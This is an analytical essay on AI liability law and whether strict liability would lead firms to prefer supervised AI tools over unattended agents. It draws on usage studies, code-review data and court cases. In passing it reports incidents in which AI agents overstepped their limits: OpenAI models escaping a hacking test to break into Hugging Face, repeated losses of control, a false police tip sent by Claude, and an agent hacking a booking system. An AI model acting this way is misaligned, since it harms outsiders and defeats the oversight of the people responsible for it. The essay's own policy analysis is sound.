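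Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear that cost. These cases suggest that a company has much stronger commercial reasons to control an AI that might wreck its own business than one that might hurt strangers.

### How much do people leave to agents?

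By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is also weak evidence of whether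 anyone was watching during the other turns.

Users who keep the approval step approve 93 per cent of requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. This could mean that most requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them.

When Anthropic measured unattended work, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Human involvement was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often cannot tell whether a customer checks the work later.

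A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and examined who made them. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about twelve for experts and five for novices, so the people best able to check the work were also handing over more of it.

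These users still direct the work, but they do not decide each step. Whether they comply with a tool-only norm depends on how many of the decisions they delegate are consequential. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much people delegate.

Agents have spread unevenly. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 per cent of users with business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's staff. According to *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of the same research, about two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once, while the median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on a single day in June 2026.

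OpenAI's staff have free access and unusual expertise, so their usage shows what people do when almost nothing discourages them. The Next Web points out that every number in the study comes from a company that sells the product. The same is true of Anthropic's figures. Both companies gain if agents look popular, and Anthropic also gains if they look well supervised.

### What do firms gain?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single firm. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

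Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use it, and two alternative methods found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The company also put no limit on spending, and its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

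Human review declined as output grew. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Nobody had told the reviewers to review less. The company had set a target for output, and checking could not keep up, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

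Less human checking had so far done the company little obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although this measure misses slow damage such as security holes or code that nobody understands.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, when it was already lower than for others, to below 30 per cent. The median gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes was 8 percentage points, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced.

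None of this evidence separates unattended agents from supervised ones, the comparison that matters most for a tool-only norm. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closest. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. It counted commits (saved bundles of changes) and releases (finished versions for people to use).

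| Tools in use | Rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Autocomplete and supervised agents | 140% |
| Autocomplete, supervised agents and unattended agents | 180% |

The rise from 140 to 180 per cent means that unattended agents added roughly 15 per cent to the output of a developer who already had supervised ones. Releases rose by only 30 per cent in total. Demirer and colleagues attribute none of this rise to unattended agents, which cannot publish a release on their own, though some of the code the agents wrote presumably ended up in the finished software. The line between supervised and unattended agents is also blurred, because developers can use Codex or Claude Code either way.

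*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) gives even more reason for scepticism. It found that autonomous agents sped up projects only where developers had not already been using AI tools, and that they made the code more complex either way. This suggests that a firm with good supervised agents gains only modestly from leaving them unattended.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so more code is a poor substitute for more review. In their model, if human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ measures how strongly that stage depends on the code it receives. If θ is one half, output can rise by at most 26 per cent.

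For now, the need for human review makes agents less valuable, which helps the case for tools. But it also means a firm could gain a lot by automating review. The first firm that can do so safely will no longer face this limit, and a firm that pays nothing for accidents may automate review before it is safe.

### When does a firm choose the agent?

A firm that wants to make money picks the agent when its extra value exceeds the extra harm that the firm itself expects to pay for:

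V(agent) − V(tool) > C(agent) − C(tool)

V is what the system is worth to the firm in a year, and C is what the firm expects to pay for harm in a year. To calculate C, the firm multiplies the yearly chance of each kind of accident by the amount it would have to pay, and adds up the results. Harm to other people is part of C only if the firm pays for it.

Suppose a firm can use either an agent or a tool for the same work. All the numbers below are invented.

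| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm per year | $10m | $6m |
| Yearly chance of a $100m harm to outsiders | 2% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of a $100bn catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

With no liability, C is zero for both systems, so the agent is worth $4m a year more to the firm. The difference would be the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times as likely, because the firm pays for none of it. Damages or compulsory insurance could change the result by adding to C. Competition can change it too, since a tool may be worth less than $6m once rivals have agents. This is one reason voluntary pledges are hard to keep.

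The condition treats agent and tool as the only options, but a firm can also add approval steps to an agent. It would keep each step whose reduction in expected harm to the firm outweighs the delay. If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a firm could require a signature for those and lose very little speed, provided that the software identified them reliably. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems of this kind, but they consider the risks to everyone. A firm considers only the risks to itself, so without liability it would keep an approval step that protects its own database but might well drop one that protects only strangers.

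## Who is liable today when an AI agent causes harm?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during a test of their hacking skills. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment and reached the open internet. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, they inferred that Hugging Face probably held the data behind the test and broke in to get it. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya stresses in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that nobody had told the models to attack the company.

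American law doesn't yet make clear whether a firm should expect to pay for accidents like this. The lawsuits over the break-in are only weeks or months old, and lawyers disagree about which rules OpenAI broke, if any.

### A hacking law that requires intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Some provisions cover unintended damage, but only if the intrusion itself was intentional. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 can also sue, but must also prove that the intrusion was intentional.

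OpenAI's engineers had only set the models a test, not ordered them to break into Hugging Face. If an engineer had ordered the break-in, the case would be simple, because the models would have been the engineer's tools. The models cannot be defendants, since the law does not recognise them as persons. The federal appeals court for the western states similarly ruled that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, though the person behind it might (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

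Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares the models with employees. He writes that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's conduct (quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it supervised them carefully. But this doctrine applies only when the employee has committed a wrong. A model commits no wrong in the legal sense, so the doctrine does not make OpenAI liable for a model's conduct. Weil concludes that an agent's conduct might be criminal if a person had done it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

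The intent requirement also makes hacking law a greater threat to people who supervise AI as a tool than to people who let it run unsupervised as an agent. A programmer who approves each command knows what the program is about to do and can be guilty of doing it, while one who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't know about a break-in it commits. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That might catch a company that switched off its monitoring to avoid bad news, but probably not one that was merely overconfident. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act is poorly suited to the careless release of a dangerous system.

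### What Hugging Face could claim

Most civil claims do not require intent. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. This conflicts less with Weil's view than it seems to, because Clyde & Co is considering who would be responsible, while Weil is pointing out that a victim also needs a rule that the responsible party has broken.

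The obvious rule to apply is negligence. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the break-in, and that the break-in caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

It looks fairly easy to argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. It chose to test hacking skills with safeguards lowered, so an attack on an outsider was a foreseeable accident. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that the test came from a May 2026 paper whose sixteen authors included OpenAI staff, and that the paper documented how agents taking the test look for ways to attack. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI also missed obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could reply that it followed ordinary industry practice, which courts treat as evidence, but not proof, of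 reasonable care.

It is harder to show a loss that can be compensated, because American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial harm when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Much of what a hacked company loses is purely financial, such as staff time and investigators' fees. Hugging Face could argue that its data and systems are property, and it might win, but a third party whose business only slowed down during the clean-up probably would not.

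Negligence also leaves out accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Judges sometimes define care by a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947: a party is careless if the cost of a precaution it omitted (B) is lower than the probability of the accident it would have prevented (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would save $1.5 million a year in expected harm, so a firm that omits it is careless. A firm that adopts it has done its duty, and if the accident happens anyway, the victim bears the whole $100 million. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore doubts whether negligence is an adequate framework for rogue agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Reasonable care may well be unable to do so. OpenAI described the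 Hugging Face episode as a challenge that every major laboratory has faced, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to remove the risk.

### A victim who will not sue

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI over the hack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Liability depends on a victim who is willing to sue, and a company whose business depends on AI developers can have good commercial reasons not to.

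Other parties have taken action, but with weaker remedies. On 29 September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law because it was not the company that the models hacked. It argues that the incident diverted its own work and resources. LASST also alleges a breach of the state's hacking statute, which, like the federal one, requires a particular state of mind. It claims that the agents acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

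LASST can also draw on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, knowledge or whatever else an existing claim requires, and the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, so OpenAI would not have to compensate anyone even if LASST won outright. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

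California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. He wants the company to restore money that others lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts can count each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $300 million when they did so in a case about medical implants. The claim that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards could therefore cost it much more than the break-in. OpenAI answers that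 it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out.

Other states are still investigating. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier, has issued a subpoena. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether consumer-protection law was breached. No single regulator coordinates these cases, which should suit people who distrust central authority, but officials are doing most of the enforcement that a liability system is supposed to leave to victims.

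### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a smaller but legally even more awkward incident. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called it unacceptable that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

A person who sent such a tip could be prosecuted, since Pennsylvania punishes anyone who offers the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. But the offence requires knowledge, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. A negligence claim doesn't help either, because the police lost only a little time and American cities usually cannot bill a careless party for ordinary police work. An innocent person arrested because of the tip would have suffered serious harm, but would still have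 had to prove that Anthropic was careless.

The police tip is therefore a better example of Weil's gap than the Hugging Face break-in, for which negligence is at least a plausible claim. Four advocacy groups have tried to avoid this problem by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the tip alongside the break-in and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Like LASST, the groups want an order that changes the companies' behaviour, so they do not have to show how much loss each incident caused.

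### Words are easier than deeds

Companies have had much less success disowning what their systems tell people. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission. It held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

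That decision involved a tiny sum and does not bind other courts, but a German court reached a similar result in June 2026 with far more money at stake. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that the court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers and know better than to trust AI blindly, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Schneier calculates that Google may publish 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, and most of the errors are harmless. Even so, if the ruling holds, Google would have to make the summaries much more accurate or withdraw them in Germany.

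A chatbot that answers questions and a search engine that summarises web pages are both tools, since the reader decides what to do with the answer. So far, companies have lost most clearly in cases about tools, while the cases about agents are undecided. Air Canada and Google lost because they were speaking to the public under their own names, so a court needed only to treat the machine's words as the company's, and not because their systems lacked autonomy. An airline whose agent sold tickets unattended would probably be just as bound by the sale. Nearly all American states have adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Liability is easier to escape when an agent does something to a stranger that nobody asked it to do.

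### Developer, deployer and user

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. If American law applied and the loss were large enough to justify a lawsuit, the bumped customer could try three kinds of claim against three parties.

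| | Negligence | Product liability | Responsibility for the agent's acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Liable if a sensible person would have foreseen the hack or stopped it | Not liable, since the user sold nothing | Answers for bookings and messages within the request; probably not for a hack |
| Deployer | Liable if it gave the agent too much access or watched it too little | Possibly liable as the seller of a defective product | Answers for what the agent promises on its behalf |
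| Developer | Liable if it released the model without reasonable limits or warnings | Possibly liable for a defective design or missing warnings | Rarely liable, unless it also runs the agent |

In American law, an agent has to be a person who agrees to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the subject, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Users can therefore be held to the purchases their software makes, but they are not guilty of a hack it carries out unless they intended it. Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them as such.

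Product liability is strict in name, but in many states a plaintiff alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which is close to proving negligence. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, and lawyers now routinely plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn with negligence claims on the same two grounds. Product liability would be little use to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the models itself and had not sold them.

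The developer's liability is the least certain. A victim of the fitness-class agent would have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the deployer's software around it or the user's request, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that the remaining gaps in liability for agents are widest for model developers. This matters for a tool-only norm because developers decide how easily a model can run unattended. If they rarely pay damages, the pressure from liability falls on deployers and users, who can only choose from what developers offer.

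Contracts often move the loss further away from the developer. For example, a booking company might pay $20,000 a year for a model under terms that limit the developer's liability to twelve months of fees. If the company's agent does $2 million of damage to a gym and the gym wins in court, the company can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. If the contract also includes an indemnity, the company must reimburse the developer for whatever the gym wins from the developer directly. The gym never signed the contract, so it can still sue both. But a small deployer may go bankrupt before it pays, and its insurer may have excluded AI from the policy.

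Contract terms could support the norm of keeping AI a tool. A developer could indemnify customers generously if they keep a person in charge, and not at all if they let the agent run unsupervised. But a developer with strong bargaining power can push the risk onto every customer.

### Europe's new product rules

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly makes it one, including AI. Its maker is liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. If a company builds another developer's model into its product, that developer counts as the maker of a component, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Neither can exclude this liability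 by contract.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules suit AI because even its makers often cannot explain a particular output.

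But the directive protects only individuals, and only against some kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs. A clinic that loses its appointment records has no claim under the directive, though a patient injured as a result might. Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the break-in had happened in Europe after the deadline, because it is a company and because models under internal test are not yet on the market. A maker can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers of unpredictable agents are likely to rely on this defence where it is available.

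In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European business harmed by an agent therefore has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

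Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, names Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among those who see gaps in the law, particularly when companies' experiments harm outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answers that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Fines may well discourage carelessness, but they go to the public purse and don't compensate victims. They also depend on a central regulator, which liability was supposed to make less necessary.

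### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House chief AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules would. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The same month, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). After the false police tip, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

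The administration has some support from legal scholars. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. He praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, for adapting old principles to new situations. *Moffatt* is a good example, since the tribunal needed no new statute. But Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking prosecutions, and he asked Congress to make developers strictly liable, which suggests that he does not think existing law is enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, shares the administration's faith in liability but thinks the law would need three changes for it to work.

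Bessent's principle, that creators are liable for whatever they build, is stricter than the law he was defending. Under it, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face damages however careful it had been, and Anthropic would be liable for the police tip. At present a victim usually has to prove carelessness, a defect or intent, as well as a loss that the courts recognise. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan is closer to Bessent's principle because it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

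## Would stricter liability favour tools over agents?

Drivers are liable for accidents only if they were negligent, but people who blast rock with dynamite are strictly liable. In 1980 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that this difference affects how much people drive or blast, as well as how carefully they do it.

Negligence and strict liability both give people a reason to take care, since carelessness leads to damages. But under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care isn't liable for accidents, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Courts could treat an unnecessary trip as careless, but they almost never do, because they would have to know what the trip was worth to the driver. A blaster, who is strictly liable, also pays for accidents that care could not prevent, and so will turn down a job that is worth less than the harm it is likely to do.

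In a simple version of Shavell's model, a person carries on an activity z times, gains b(z) from it in total and spends x on care each time. The expected harm to strangers each time is h(x), which falls as x rises. Suppose the law requires an amount of care x*. Under negligence, the person continues until the gain from doing the activity once more only covers the cost of care, at b′(z) = x*. Under strict liability, the person stops sooner, at b′(z) = x* + h(x*), because they also pay for the expected harm each time.

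The term h(x*) matters most for a tool-only norm. If a company that sells unattended agents tests them, monitors them and follows its industry's best practice, it pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that remain, even if its agents cause far more of them than a tool would. Under strict liability it pays for all of them, so the more accidents autonomy adds, the more it costs the company.

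Negligence law can still protect individual approval steps. If an agent deletes a customer's records without asking, a court might well decide that a confirmation message was so easy to add that leaving it out was careless. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), calling it the common law's most general and flexible claim. But a court is unlikely to find a company careless for selling unattended agents at all when its main competitors sell them too.

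### Adding damages to the example

The invented firm can again choose between an agent worth $10m a year and a tool worth $6m. Each year the agent has a 2 per cent chance of doing $100m of harm to outsiders and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $100bn catastrophe. For the tool, the chances are 0.1 per cent and 0.0001 per cent. This time we assume the firm already takes reasonable care.

| What the firm pays for | Agent's value after expected damages | Tool's value after expected damages | Better choice |
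|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it was careful (negligence) | $10m | $6m | Agent, by $4m |
| Ordinary harm only | $8m | $5.9m | Agent, by $2.1m |
| Ordinary harm and the whole catastrophe | −$2m | $5.8m | Tool, by $7.8m |
| Both, but the firm has only $1bn to lose | $7.9m | $5.9m | Agent, by about $2.0m |

Strict liability for ordinary harm costs the firm $2m a year if it uses the agent and $0.1m if it uses the tool. This firm would still choose the agent despite the $1.9m difference, but a firm that gained less than that from autonomy would choose the tool. There may be many such firms, since unattended agents seem to add only about 15 per cent to the output of programmers who already have supervised agents.

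The catastrophe is 200 times less likely than the ordinary accident, yet it accounts for $10m of the agent's $12m in expected harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would lose money on the agent and choose the tool. Whether strict liability favours tools therefore depends mostly on whether firms expect that they would have to pay for a catastrophe if one happened.

### A firm with too little to lose

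A firm with $1bn loses the same $1bn whether it does $1bn of damage or $100bn. It cannot pay for the rest, so liability for the rest does not deter it. Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. In the example, strict liability for the agent's catastrophe therefore adds only 0.01 per cent of $1bn to the firm's expected annual costs, instead of $10m. That is $100,000, or about one junior employee's salary.

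This firm would need to have about $21bn to lose before the tool became the better financial choice. The biggest technology companies have more than that, but an engineered pandemic could cost trillions, and nobody would collect damages after human extinction. The firms with the least to lose also have the strongest financial reason to choose the agent, which is the riskier system.

Large companies can exploit this too. Commenters on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after the Hugging Face break-in, predict that people would set up limited companies just to run AI models, and that developers would move dangerous models into shell companies. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability grew, and attributed the increase to attempts to avoid liability.

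A legislature could respond by requiring firms to carry insurance, making a richer party pay, or letting courts charge a firm for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, prefers to charge firms early. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he names two shortcomings of American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He would make developers strictly liable and make punitive damages more widely available.

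In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil bases strict liability for frontier AI on an existing legal category, comparing the technology to dynamite and pet tigers. The law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when those doing them are careful. Weil concedes that including software development would extend the category significantly, but thinks the extension fits the reasoning behind the category. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could be a problem for anyone who wants to use strict liability to discourage agents. Only a few companies train frontier models, but tens of millions of people now use agents, so a court might apply strict liability to training and not to unattended use. A developer would then be strictly liable for a tool built on a frontier model as well as for an agent.

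Weil proposes punitive damages as a response to the judgment-proof problem. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he discusses letting people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Nobody can collect full damages for a catastrophe, but a smaller accident may reveal that a company risked causing one. A court could then make the company pay for that risk as well as for the accident.

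The example shows how this could work for the firm with $1bn:

1. The agent's catastrophe would leave $99bn of damages unpaid. At a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent, the firm imposes $9.9m a year of expected harm that it will never pay for.
2. The $100m accident happens in 2 per cent of years. To recover $9.9m a year on average, courts would have to add $495m to the compensation each time.
3. The same calculation for the tool gives $99m.
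4. The firm can afford either sum, so it now bears the full expected harm, and the tool wins by $7.8m again.

This depends on accidents giving enough warning. If only one in ten of the agent's accidents revealed the danger of a catastrophe, the court would have to add $4.95bn, which the firm doesn't have. A system that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe might give no warning at all. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. If the court thought the chance was ten times smaller, it would award less than $50m.

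American law sets further obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful firm would owe none unless the law changed. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $495m award is about five times the compensation and might survive. But the most informative near misses may do very little harm. If a victim spent $1m cleaning up after an agent that almost caused a catastrophe, punitive damages above $10m would be hard to defend.

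### Users first or developers first?

In the example, one firm makes the choice and pays for the harm. In practice, a developer designs the agent and somebody else runs it, so a legislature has to decide which of them should pay.

Buterin would place liability on users first, because it is often unclear how the way a developer builds a model affects what people do with it. A user who is liable for what a system does will prefer one that regularly checks what the user wants. He thinks this would encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", like the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese cartoons, rather than self-sustaining artificial life.

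Buterin would make deployers and developers liable as well as users, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. But he thinks the average customer of an AI company is big enough to be worth suing, so even if only users were liable, developers would have to offer products that don't get their customers sued. His general principle is a "tax" on control, under which a company that keeps control of a system would have to use part of that control (he suggests 20 per cent) for public purposes.

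Users' lack of expertise is another difficulty. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* doubts whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all the risk. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio had presumably not expected it to do so. Strict liability might have led him to avoid agents altogether, as supporters of a tool-only norm would want, but only if he had known about the risk before he switched the agent on.

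Buterin's most unusual target is the owner of equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. If an AI hacked a hospital's servers and used them to attack a power grid, the hospital would have to pay some of the damages. This would give almost everyone with a computer a reason to secure it, which suits d/acc because it strengthens defence without a central authority. It also corrects a weakness of strict liability, since people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. But it wouldn't favour tools over agents, because the hospital didn't choose the agent, and whoever did might pay less because the hospital would cover part of the damages.

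The Future of Life Institute would do nearly the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill, a text for legislatures to adopt, that would make only frontier developers strictly liable. It exempts users and deployers on the ground that they have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, and it cancels contracts that make them reimburse the developer. The strict rule applies once a model causes at least one of these harms, in a single event or within twelve months:

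- more than 100 deaths
- serious injury to more than 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage

Users would then bear the cost of autonomy only through the price. If agents are more likely than tools to cause a catastrophe, a liable developer should charge more for them, and some customers will choose the tool. This works if the developer expects to pay the damages. Suppose that, under this bill, the developer of the agent in the example is liable for the catastrophe, while the careful firm owes nothing for ordinary accidents. A developer with unlimited funds would have to charge $9.9m a year more for the agent than for the tool, far more than the $4m the agent adds, but one with only $1bn would have to add just $99,000. The bill applies strict liability to the losses that judgment-proof companies cannot pay, so it relies on frontier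 developers being very rich.

### Should the rule depend on autonomy?

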